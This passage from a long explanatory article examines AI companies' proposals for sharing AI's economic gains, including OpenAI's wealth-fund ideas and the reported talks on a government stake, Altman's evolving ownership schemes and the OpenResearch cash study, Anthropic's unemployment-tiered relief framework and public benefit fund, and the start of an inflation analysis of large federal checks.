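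Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, said people had already put forward all of the paper's ideas at nine Senate policy sessions in 2023 and 2024. In her view, there has been no way to carry them out. An essay in Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial" and objected that the section on helping workers start companies with AI reads as a product pitch, with no stated role for state or federal government. Gardels was also wary of OpenAI's self-interest, but thought the paper more comprehensive than anything elected politicians had produced. He and Feliz can both be right, since specialists can be familiar with ideas that no party has put in its program.

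### Fourteen research grants

OpenAI reported that by June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones. On August 17 it announced grants for 14 projects, described in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million, about $71,000 each on average, and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. They last six months, and the results are due in 2027.

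Several could supply details that the paper lacks. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, will study how AI could shift revenue among wages, profits and capital gains, and compare the options for taxing them. A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link measurable signs of disruption to particular policy responses, which has to be done before anyone can set a threshold. The Progressive Policy Institute will build a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would start paying when a whole occupation changes. It might pay the claims processor even if national unemployment stayed low.

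The wealth fund gets less attention, and none of the 14 summaries includes a design for the American fund OpenAI proposed. A European think tank will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, pension-based ownership and other models.

The grants partly address Velasco's criticism, because independent organizations will develop and criticize the ideas, although OpenAI chose those organizations and is paying them. The grants do not address Leicht's call for political effort rather than more research. The separate OpenAI Foundation also plans to fund support for workers in transition, possibly including insurance against lost wages and easier access to unemployment benefits.

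### Talks about a government stake in OpenAI

OpenAI has come closest to contributing to the fund in private talks with the Trump administration. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman and White House officials had been discussing a government stake in the company for more than a year when the Financial Times reported the talks at the start of July. OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to help start the public wealth fund.

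The idea was already under public debate in June. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. On June 5, Trump told reporters that a public stake would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and "would be a beautiful thing", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026).

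NBC Palm Springs (2026) calculated that a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. That is about $125 for each American, and 42,600 times the cash that OpenAI put into the research grants. A 1% stake would be worth about $8.5 billion. Existing shareholders would bear the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government until it held 5% of the company, an investor with $1,000,000 of stock would be left with about $950,000.

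The talks gave the first concrete answer to who would seed the fund. The fund that OpenAI described in April would own diversified assets and pay out returns, but this one would begin with stock in a single company that has struggled to make a profit. To pay citizens, it would have to wait for dividends or sell some shares. OpenAI hopes that other AI developers will give similar stakes, which would spread the risk a little, but it is unclear whether they support the idea. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the shares might instead go into Trump Accounts. Children would then benefit first, and the claims processor might get nothing.

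OpenAI sees the stake as a way to let the public share in the gains from AI. The Decoder suggested that the company may want to soften political opposition, and Prospect suggested that giving up 5% would be a bargain if it protected the company from regulation. OpenAI could have all of these motives, and the stake could be worth accepting even if the offer is self-interested. That would depend largely on what the government gave up in return, which no reported terms cover.

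The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early, and a person familiar with them told Axios that they were "very preliminary". As of July the two sides had not agreed on final terms, and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times. Later in the summer, Prospect still treated the stake as a proposal. An agreement of this size would probably need an act of Congress.

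## Altman's move from cash payments to shared ownership

In late April, about two months before the press reported the talks on a government stake, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had. He said a fixed cash payment could still be useful and was in some ways a good idea, but he had become more interested in collective ownership, perhaps through a public stake in computing capacity, shares or something else. The interview, *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), came out on April 29 as an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, though the Asia Business Daily gives the date as April 30.

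Altman's reason was that AI will upset the balance between labor and capital, so people will need a shared stake in the gains. For example, in an economy that produces $100,000 per person, a payment of $12,000 a year to everyone equals 12% of average output. If output doubles and the extra income goes to the owners of capital, the same payment equals only 6%, and people who live on it fall far behind the owners. A stake that grew with the economy would still equal 12%.

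A government could get the same result with cash by tying the payment to the size of the economy. Altman once proposed something similar.

### From a share of GDP to a tax paid in stock

In the November 2017 blog post *American Equity*, Altman suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars and rise to a total of 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled from its 2017 level of about $60,000. At about $120,000 per person, that would be $12,000 to $24,000 a year per resident, or somewhat more per adult citizen. Altman compared this to owning a share in America, but he left open whether people could transfer their share or borrow against it, and without those rights the plan would have been a basic income linked to growth.

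Altman (2021) turned the idea into a tax plan in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero, leaving companies and land as the main sources of wealth. He therefore proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would tax both. Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and money each year to every citizen over 18.

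Altman preferred a tax in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. A company could pay by issuing new shares, which costs it no cash but reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company. After ten years at the full rate, the original owners would hold about 78% of the company.

Altman projected that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His assumptions give nearly that figure:

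- **Companies.** Their total value doubles from $50 trillion to $100 trillion, and the tax itself then knocks 15% off. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $85 trillion raises about $2.1 trillion a year in shares.
- **Land.** Its value doubles from $30 trillion to $60 trillion and also loses 15%. A 2.5% tax on $51 trillion raises about $1.3 trillion a year in dollars.

This comes to roughly $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in cash for each of 250 million adults. If values had stayed flat instead of doubling, the total would be about $6,800. The estimate is also a little high because it includes companies too small to owe the tax. But Altman expected technology to make goods much cheaper, so that $13,500 would buy more than it did in 2021.

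Nobody could sell or borrow against future distributions. Otherwise someone in debt might trade a lifetime of payments for a lump sum, and ownership would become concentrated again. The essay doesn't ban people from selling shares they have already received, and Altman wanted people to use the money however they liked. A recipient who sold the shares every year would in effect have a basic income that rose and fell with the stock market.

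William Gale, a tax economist at Brookings, liked the aim but worried about avoidance. In GovAI's seminar transcript *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he pointed out that people could move their money out of companies and land and into gold, art or yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not compound in value and that he had given up some fairness to get a tax that was simple to collect. I think Altman's argument is stronger for large listed companies, since their shares are publicly priced every day.

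 Land is harder, because most plots go years without a sale, and Altman's essay spends several sentences on how assessors might value them.

OpenAI would fall under the company tax Altman once proposed. At its March valuation of $852 billion, the 2.5% tax would be about $21 billion a year in stock, so the 5% stake under discussion in July equals two years of the tax. Even if Congress had passed the plan in 2021, OpenAI would not owe that much yet, because the full rate would apply only after GDP had grown by 50%, and large private companies could postpone payment for a limited time.

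### Universal basic compute

In May 2024 Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that everyone should get a share of the AI itself, "a slice of GPT-7's compute", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. GPT-7 stood for a future OpenAI model, and compute is the chip capacity that runs it. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

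Only the first two produce income. The claims processor from the earlier example could use her slice to run a small business, perhaps one that helps patients appeal rejected claims, but she would need customers who didn't want to use their own slices for that. Or she could sell her slice to a company that needs more capacity and use the money to pay her rent.

Altman put numbers on the idea in July 2025, on episode *#599* of *This Past Weekend*, the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He imagined a world that generates 20 quintillion tokens a year, a token being roughly a word of AI output. Twelve quintillion would go to the ordinary market, and 8 billion people would split the other eight quintillion. Altman, who was making up the figures as he spoke, said this would give each person a trillion tokens, but the correct figure is a billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion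 tokens would sell for $1 million and a billion for $1,000.

The price of AI output has been falling, and Altman expects it to keep falling. At the 2022 seminar he predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every two years, or even every 18 months. *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a more dramatic version of this prediction. If the price halves every two years, a yearly allotment of a billion tokens that sells for $1,000 today will sell for $500 in two years and about $31 in ten.

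A fixed percentage of the world's tokens would hold its value better than a fixed number of them. If the world generated twice as many tokens each time the price halved, the claims processor would have twice as many to sell and would still make $1,000. Her income would rise if token output grew faster than that and fall if it grew more slowly. In effect, she would own a share of total spending on AI.

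Even so, the resale value could be low when people most need the money. Employers have more reason to replace workers when AI is cheap, and millions of people who had just lost their wages might all try to sell their compute at once. The allotment works better if AI stays scarce and expensive and rich people buy most of it, which is Altman's concern according to the Asia Business Daily. Everyone would then have some access, and those who sold theirs would get a good price.

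### How far Altman has moved

Nine months before the *Atlantic* interview, Altman told Von that he "used to be really excited" about basic income and was still "kind of excited" about it, but that he liked "universal basic wealth" better. He said people need agency and a voice in the future, and that a monthly dividend from an economy run by AI would not feel good. He had already said "Make everybody an owner" at the 2022 seminar, where he also called basic income half of the solution.

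Altman has gradually become less enthusiastic about cash payments, and his interest in shared ownership goes back at least to 2017. The more striking change is that he has become less specific. In 2021 he named two taxes, their rates, the recipients and a sum per adult, but in April 2026 he named none of these.

### The OpenResearch cash study

Altman also helped pay for one of the largest American tests of unconditional cash. He raised $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own, and the nonprofit OpenResearch ran it. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so later differences between the groups can reasonably be attributed to the money.

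Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower, and their partners cut back on work by about as much.

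Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar reduced the household's other income by 29 cents, a total of about $3,300 a year. That still left the household about $8,100 better off.

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Those who were out of work stayed out of work somewhat longer but did not find better jobs. They were no more likely to start a business, though they showed more interest in doing so. They spent more in every category, mostly on everyday goods and services, and saved little. Their well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

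Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objected to the conclusion that cash makes people "less productive". He has an interest in the question because he runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that distributes cash. But the 5–6% drop in hours and income is moderate, as Vivalt and colleagues also say. It is harder to argue that recipients swapped paid work for other useful work, because the researchers looked for extra time spent on child care, job searches and self-improvement and could rule out even small increases.

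OpenResearch also reports that recipients used some kinds of health care more, but it found little evidence that they became healthier. They were more likely to report a disability that limited their work, possibly because they saw doctors more often and received a diagnosis.

Later papers examined how the payments affected families. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Parents' stress fell in the first year, but the effect had disappeared by the second. Children's school results did not measurably improve in the short run. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in how couples divided work or made decisions. Some signs of partner violence declined, particularly for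 women, but most of those estimates were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

These modest results may have reduced Altman's interest in cash, but they can't have given him the idea of ownership, because he wrote *American Equity* three years before the first payment. When he proposed universal basic compute on a podcast in 2024, he also said that positive results from the study would soon appear, according to TechSpot. Press accounts of the *Atlantic* interview mention the results alongside his change of mind, but the reason they attribute to him concerns labor and capital.

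### What the study can say about an economy with little work

The recipients lived in an economy that still had jobs, and 58% of the participants were employed, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research. The study therefore measured how people respond to some extra money when they can still choose to work. After mass displacement, many people would not have that choice. The claims processor would have been too old to take part, and $12,000 a year would replace only about 17% of her former $70,000 salary.

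The cut in working hours would also hardly matter if machines did most of the work, whereas today an hour less work usually means less output and less tax revenue. The findings on well-being may carry over better, since they suggest that extra cash alone does not keep people happier for long. But losing a job and its salary is a much larger change than gaining $1,000 a month. Three years of payments to scattered households also cannot show what would happen to prices, taxes or social expectations if everyone were paid permanently.

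*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) looks instead at groups that have faced less economic pressure to work. Before the oil price crash of 2014, many citizens of the Gulf states could count on a secure, well-paid government job with a light workload, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees. This is encouraging for incomes that depend on a state's wealth, but those people still had jobs. The evidence on retirees has a different weakness. Some samples included only people who had lived about eight years into retirement, who were probably healthier than average.

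The "AI Dividend", a small American program, comes closer to the relevant population because it pays $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs or income because of AI. The nonprofits AI Commons Project and What We Will started it in March, and its first $300,000 is enough for 25 people. Their accounts may help show what displaced workers need, but 25 people are far too few to measure an effect on employment of the size Vivalt and colleagues found.

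### The meeting with Bernie Sanders

Altman met Sanders at his own request in Sanders's Senate office in the first week of June. In the meeting, which lasted nearly an hour, Altman told Sanders that he could not support a 50% public stake. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (2026) cites people with knowledge of the conversation, who said that Altman still offered to work with Sanders to promote public ownership in general.

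Altman had political reasons to look for allies. Earlier that week he had appeared at the site of a large Michigan data center that local activists and some Democrats opposed. Public ownership also had some support among Republicans, since the Trump administration had taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel the year before.

Sanders and Altman have both proposed taxes that companies would pay in shares. An article from the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, describes Sanders's version as a tax on AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. Altman's 2021 proposal covered all large companies. The plans differ mainly in speed and in who would hold the stock. Sanders would move half of each company into a public fund at once, a stake the article values at $7 trillion. Altman would give the shares to individual citizens at a rate of 2.5% a year, which would take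 about 28 years to reduce the original shareholders' stake to half.

His token example could cost AI companies even more than Sanders's plan. Eight of the 20 quintillion tokens is 40% of all output, and Altman did not say who would pay for generating them. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $80 million in costs makes a profit of $20 million. If the public owned half of the company, the other shareholders would still have a claim on $10 million of that profit. If the company instead had to give away 40% of its output without compensation, its revenue would fall to $60 million and it would lose $20 million a year. Altman called the token scheme a crazy idea and possibly a bad one, so it would be unfair to hold him to it, but it shows that the effect of a given percentage depends on whether it applies to ownership or output.

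Any cooperation with Sanders had limits. In early October, Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis? Mass Extinction?'* (2026) reported that Sanders had publicly asked Altman which "bad things" the world should accept for the sake of AI, and had called for a pause on advanced systems. Sanders can consistently support both a pause and public ownership of half of OpenAI, but Altman is unlikely to campaign for a pause.

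## Amodei's support for relief that grows with unemployment

Two months before Altman described his token scheme to Von, Amodei suggested taxing AI output and letting the government distribute the money. He gave a rate for that tax but has not given one for any other tax since. By the time Musk called for federal checks in April 2026, Amodei had also published two long essays partly about income, and Anthropic had surveyed other people's policy ideas. The plan that links relief to the unemployment rate came later, in June.

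### What Amodei had said by April 2026

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected people to keep their economic value for some time. If AI can do 90% of a job, the person who does the other 10% gets more done and may be worth more to an employer. In the long run, though, he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". A large universal basic income might then help, but he suspected it would be only a small part of a solution. He also raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding.

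Amodei suggested the token tax in an interview with Axios in May 2025. Each time a customer's use of a model brought in revenue, perhaps 3% of it would go to the government for redistribution. Unlike corporate income tax, the token tax would be owed even in years when an AI company made a loss. Amodei acknowledged that the tax was against his own economic interest.

The invented firm that replaced its ten employees pays its AI supplier $400,000 a year, so the 3% tax would raise $12,000. The government lost about $153,000 in payroll tax when those employees left, and the rate would have to be about 38% to replace all of it. The comparison is slightly unfair to Amodei, because the tax would also raise money from AI that replaces nobody. Even so, a 3% tax could pay for some retraining but not for many people's living costs.

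That October, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted nine kinds of policy by how much disruption would justify them. The company said these were not necessarily its own positions. One group was meant to suit almost any future, and included faster permits for data centers and subsidies of about $10,000 a year for employers who create formal trainee positions. The faster permits would help Anthropic whether or not AI displaced any workers.

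For moderate job losses, the survey included taxes on tokens or computing capacity and a program of about $700 million a year for workers displaced by automation. If only 100,000 claims processors qualified, the program would come to $7,000 each per year. The ideas for severe losses included a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI, a value-added tax and a low-rate tax on business wealth, but basic income was not among the survey's nine ideas.

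Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Anthropic drew on for the token tax, argue that the right tax depends on who is consuming. While people are the main consumers, a tax on tokens sold to them can raise money. If AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources, fewer tokens will be sold to people, and the government may have to tax chips and other hardware instead. This would discourage investment in computing, but it might be the only way left to collect part of the gains. Anthropic wrote that taxes of this kind deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit.

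Amodei returned to tax in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the inequality he was predicting would morally justify a stronger tax policy. He also made the practical argument to billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, an angry public will impose a bad one. In the meantime, he wanted rich people to give more away, and he criticized those in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

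He also suggested that companies that become much more valuable might keep paying employees whose work no longer earns the company anything. The invented firm could afford this, since its $600,000 in extra profit would give each of the ten former employees $60,000 a year. But its owners bought the AI to save that money, and most owners would keep it.

### Why the June plan has levels

Governments often limit taxes because they worry that higher taxes will slow growth. In his June essay, Amodei argues that AI may make growth easy but sharing it difficult, leaving the economy stuck in what he calls "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He would accept some waste in programs that protect jobs because he expects the productivity gains from AI to make up for it.

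That argument depends on the growth arriving, and Anthropic is less sure that it will than Amodei sometimes sounds. In its framework, Anthropic cites economists whose forecasts range from a modest rise in productivity to a doubling of output while wages collapse. Because of this uncertainty, the company recommends some measures immediately and others only if unemployment rises. It bases the recommendations on AI that already existed in June or would arrive within roughly a year, so parts of the framework may need revising by the middle of 2027.

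Some of the work has to be done before any of the levels is reached. Anthropic wants better official statistics, with reporting requirements for AI developers, including itself, and a small government unit that tracks AI's effects on each sector. It also wants the states to modernize their unemployment insurance systems. A new benefit is of little use if the state can't get it to people, and during the pandemic many of these systems took months to implement emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

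### About 5% unemployment

Suppose the 50-year-old claims processor still has her $70,000 job, national unemployment is about 5%, and her employer is about to replace her department with AI. Anthropic's first measure for her would be a multiyear tax credit for companies that move employees into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Her employer might, for example, have her visit customers after serious accidents.

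This credit is narrower than the wage-linked incentives in OpenAI's paper, because a company would have to change its employees' work to receive it. It could still be wasteful, since an employer might give a worker a new title and much the same work. Anthropic itself warns of fraud and of keeping unproductive firms alive.

If she loses the job anyway, she may have a capital account to draw on. Anthropic would give early access to young adults entering the workforce and to people in the occupations most exposed to AI, which probably include hers. She could withdraw money to retrain or move to another town.

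Anthropic has not said how much the government should put in each account. If it contributed $1,000, as it does for children, and the account earned 5% a year, the balance would be about $1,100 after two years. An 18-year-old who left the same amount alone until age 50 would have about $4,800. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, and says they belong at the first level because they need time to grow.

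The existing accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to let them hold stakes in AI companies too. Savers would then benefit more directly if AI developers did well, but they would also take more risk. Anthropic has an interest in this change because it could create new buyers for its shares, and millions of voters who owned them would have a reason to want the company to prosper.

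Anthropic prefers training programs tied to particular employers and industries, which have raised participants' incomes considerably in some studies, while the evidence on conventional government retraining is mixed. Anthropic also wants states to recognize one another's occupational licenses, which matters to the about 24% of American workers who hold a license or certification.

She eventually takes a job at $50,000. Wage insurance that covered half the gap would again pay her $10,000 a year. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei describes a more generous version that covers the whole gap, which would pay her $20,000. Anthropic's framework has a cap and a time limit but no figure for either.

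American research suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner and can pay for itself, because the government spends less on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Anthropic acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance is more useful at 5% unemployment than at 10%, when fewer people can find another job.

### About 10% unemployment

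At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. If a claims processor lost her job in this economy and found no work before her 26 weeks of unemployment insurance ran out, she would have received $15,600, at $600 a week.

A federal program from 1970 already adds weeks of benefits when unemployment in a state is high. But it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. After the 2008 financial crisis, people in the worst-hit states could eventually claim for up to 99 weeks, including 73 weeks of extensions. At $600 a week, another 73 weeks would give her $43,800 more. Anthropic wants extensions to start automatically and to be the same in every state, so her benefits would not depend on where she lived or how quickly Congress acted. It doesn't say how many weeks they should last.

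Longer benefits might reduce people's incentive to look for work. Anthropic cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic that found benefits had little such effect and helped families keep up essential spending. The OpenResearch study, by contrast, found that people who received $1,000 a month worked slightly less. Both findings can be right, because in a deep recession employment depends more on the number of openings than on people's willingness to apply.

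If she still has no job when the extension ends, Anthropic proposes moving her to "basic needs relief", a monthly payment meant to help people afford food, housing and health care. A 22-year-old who has been looking for a first job for some time could get it too, even though people with no work history usually can't claim unemployment insurance. People who take jobs in understaffed fields, such as elder care or public safety, would receive more. Workers in badly affected industries could also get help paying for retraining and moving.

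At this level, Anthropic would also support government rules on how quickly companies displace workers. For example, a rule that let an employer cut a department by no more than a fifth of its original size each year would stretch a one-year closure to five years. Anthropic does not propose a design like this, or say whether the rules should limit layoffs or take a milder form.

It calls for rules that apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses business to the others. This is a reasonable argument, and few AI developers have said publicly that they would accept limits on the use of their products to replace people. But it also allows Anthropic to keep selling without slowing down until Congress passes a law.

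### Unemployment above historical peaks

The third level begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", but Anthropic does not say which peak it means. The highest monthly rate since the government's modern series began in 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020. Economists put the rate in 1933, during the Great Depression, at about 25%. In today's labor force, those rates would mean about 25 million and more than 42 million people unemployed. If the threshold is the Depression rate, the country could spend years at 18% unemployment with only the measures designed for a recession.

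Suppose unemployment is above whichever peak applies and the claims processor has been out of work for three years. Her benefit of $600 a week, about $31,200 a year, is based on her old salary. As benefits continue for longer, Anthropic would move everyone toward a common floor. If the floor were $20,000, she would lose about $11,000 a year, while a former cashier whose benefit was $14,000 might gain $6,000. Anthropic argues that paying people according to a job they lost years ago becomes hard to defend as fair or as a use of public money.

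The common floor would also make it easier to introduce a basic income. Once everybody out of work gets the same amount, the remaining step is to pay people with jobs as well. That step would be very expensive, though, since most people would probably still have jobs.

Anthropic lists basic income as a possibility, along with sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI, part-ownership of AI companies for workers, and much larger capital accounts, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this level. Amodei is a little firmer, writing that a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He says taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income.

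Anthropic lists more revenue sources than Amodei does, including levies on AI use and broad taxes on consumption. People who live on benefits would pay some of the consumption tax. If a 10% tax raised all prices by 10% and the claims processor spent her entire $20,000, about $1,800 of it would go back to the government.

The funding also depends on how permanent the job losses are. When unemployment jumps suddenly, the government can borrow and repay the debt after the economy recovers. Borrowing for decades to support people who never return to work is much riskier, so Anthropic wants new taxes for that case. If inflation or a fiscal crisis came at the same time, Anthropic would look for measures that need no new spending, such as requiring private insurance.

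Anthropic would also use public money to create jobs in fields such as teaching and health care, so that people who wanted paid work could still find it. It admits that this depends partly on the value judgment that work gives people something income does not, but says these fields are already short of staff.

At this level, Anthropic expects to phase out some earlier measures because they could strengthen the link between income and employment just when the country needs to loosen it. Yet it would also expand wage insurance, which pays only people who find another job. Some people may still be changing jobs at that point, but Anthropic doesn't explain which measures it would phase out first.

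The plan's greater weakness is that it is vaguest about the people who would need the most help. Anthropic has a fair excuse, since setting a precise benefit or tax rate for an economy nobody has seen would be partly guesswork. But Amodei opens his essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act, while AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time. A basic income and the taxes to fund it would be among the hardest parts of the framework to legislate, so by his reasoning somebody should be drafting them now.

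### What the unemployment rate misses

The official unemployment rate counts people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (with an exception for people on temporary layoff). Suppose a town has 100 people in its labor force and 10 of them are unemployed, a rate of 10%. If four of the 10 give up looking, statisticians no longer count them in the labor force, and the rate falls to 6 out of 96, or about 6.3%. A program that started at 10% might now stop, even though nobody has found a job.

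The unemployment rate also does not measure falling pay. When the claims processor takes the job at $50,000, she counts as employed, just as she did at $70,000. If every displaced worker found a job at a lower wage, unemployment could stay at 5% while wages fell across whole occupations.

Anthropic concedes both points, but it gives no thresholds for the other indicators it wants governments to watch, such as labor force participation, and no rule for when indicators conflict. This was already a practical problem in the third quarter of 2026, when the labor share was at a record low but Musk could still say in September that unemployment had not risen. A government following the framework would have to decide whether the labor share alone justified any of the second-level measures.

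Tying relief to the national unemployment rate also means that people with the same loss can get different help. If the claims processor runs out of benefits, she can get basic needs relief when the rate is about 10% but not when it is 5%, even if AI has closed nearly every claims department in the country. OpenAI's regional and industry indicators would suit her case better. Anthropic proposes help for particular industries, but only at the second level.

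Still, the unemployment rate has an advantage over most alternatives. It rises whether AI or an ordinary recession caused the layoffs, so nobody has to prove why a particular worker lost a job. Relief tied to it would probably work well for a sudden wave of layoffs and badly for a slow decline in pay.

### The $350 million committed in June

One of the two investments Anthropic announced with the framework was $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will run large trials of promising policies and evaluate existing programs. Some displaced workers may receive money or training by taking part in a trial, but the fund's main purpose is to find out which policies work. The company had committed $10 million to its economic program the previous autumn.

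The other $150 million will fund a fellowship called Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 trained fellows in nonprofits for a year to help them use AI, according to 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026). That averages $150,000 per fellow, though the total has to cover more than pay. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 host organizations would also receive $10,000 each and free Claude credits.

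The fellowship is for people early in their careers, so the claims processor is unlikely to qualify. It may give 1,000 people a good start and teach nonprofits to use AI. It will also introduce several hundred organizations to Anthropic's product, and some may become paying customers when the free credits run out.

Anthropic's June promise to help pay for relief goes further than these two programs. The company said it was willing to help fund the policies it recommended, including some that private firms do not usually finance, and to pay its "fair share" of tax. It did not say how much it would pay.

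Liu (2026) reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic told investors its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. As a rough comparison, Amodei's old proposal for a 3% token tax would raise about $504 million from that quarter alone, more than both programs combined.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit shares equal to 5% of the company, if stockholders approved. 2 News put Anthropic's value at $965 billion when it reported the June programs. At that valuation, the shares would be worth about $48 billion, about 138 times the June commitments.

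The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes and cannot simply return them to the donor. An LLC has no such general duty, so the public's protection depends on the rules Anthropic adopts for the fund. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

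Because Anthropic owns the LLC, its stockholders still indirectly own the shares inside it. They give up value only when the fund distributes the shares, or sells them and spends the money. With OpenAI's proposed stake, the government would own the shares instead.

The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which the company had not disclosed when it made the announcement. If the baseline were $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion, there would be two ways to count the increase:

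- If each step is 50% of the original baseline, the company has passed two steps, at $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The fund could hold 9%, worth $180 billion.
- If each step is 50% above the last one, the company has passed only the first, because the second is at $2.25 trillion. The fund could hold 7%, worth $140 billion.

These are upper limits, since the board can decline to add anything. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Those directors may be more willing to give shares away than directors chosen by ordinary investors, but they must still balance the public benefit against stockholders' interests.

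Displaced workers might benefit from the fund, but so far they have no claim on it. Anthropic says the fund could address job losses, among other things, and might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly. On October 26, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the recipients and governance were still undecided. The claims processor might eventually receive a payment, or the money might go to medical research.

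Anthropic said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good" once it counted other pledges, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). About three-quarters of that total comes from the founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and from shares that employees pledge and the company matches. These commitments fit Amodei's January argument for philanthropy, but neither the founders nor the employees have promised the money to people who lose work to AI.

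Liu reported that Lise Buyer, who advises companies on going public, told CNBC the timing was good for Anthropic's image. She thought people could see the fund favorably if it paid for retraining or helped displaced workers find other jobs.

Relief under the June framework would increase with unemployment, whereas the fund's stake can grow in value only when Anthropic does. Both could rise if AI companies profit by replacing workers. But if unemployment reached 10% in a crash that halved Anthropic's share price, the fund would have half as much to give while millions more people needed help.

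## Whether large federal checks would cause inflation

When Musk says that large checks would not raise prices, he is relying on an old idea in economics, the quantity theory of money. Economists usually write it as MV = PY:

- **M** is the amount of money in the economy, most of it in bank accounts.
- **V** is velocity, the number of times a year that an average dollar buys newly produced goods and services.
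- **P** is the average price level.
- **Y** is output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year.

The amount of money times the number of times each dollar is spent in a year equals the price level times output, because both are the year's total spending on what the economy produces. Imagine an island with $100, where people spend each dollar twice a year on bread and the bakers make 200 loaves. A loaf costs $1. If the government prints another $100 and hands it out while the bakers still make 200 loaves, the price rises to $2. If new ovens let them bake 400 loaves, the price stays at $1, and at 600 loaves it falls to about 67 cents.

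Musk predicts that output will grow at least as fast as the money supply. His arithmetic is right as long as velocity, the rate at which money is spent, stays the same. Prices stay flat if output grows as fast as money, and fall if output grows faster. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticizes him for reducing prices to a ratio of goods to money. The ratio is a reasonable place to start, but real figures already cast doubt on his forecast.

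### A worked example at $3,000 a month

If each of about 265 million American adults received $3,000 a month, the checks would cost about $9.5 trillion a year. Musk's July remark about creating "money in the database" implies that the government would create all of that money.

M2, the usual measure of the money supply, includes cash, checking and savings accounts, small time deposits and retail money market funds. It was $23.5 trillion in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. The checks would therefore increase the money supply by about 40% in a year, and output would have to grow by the same percentage that year to keep prices flat.

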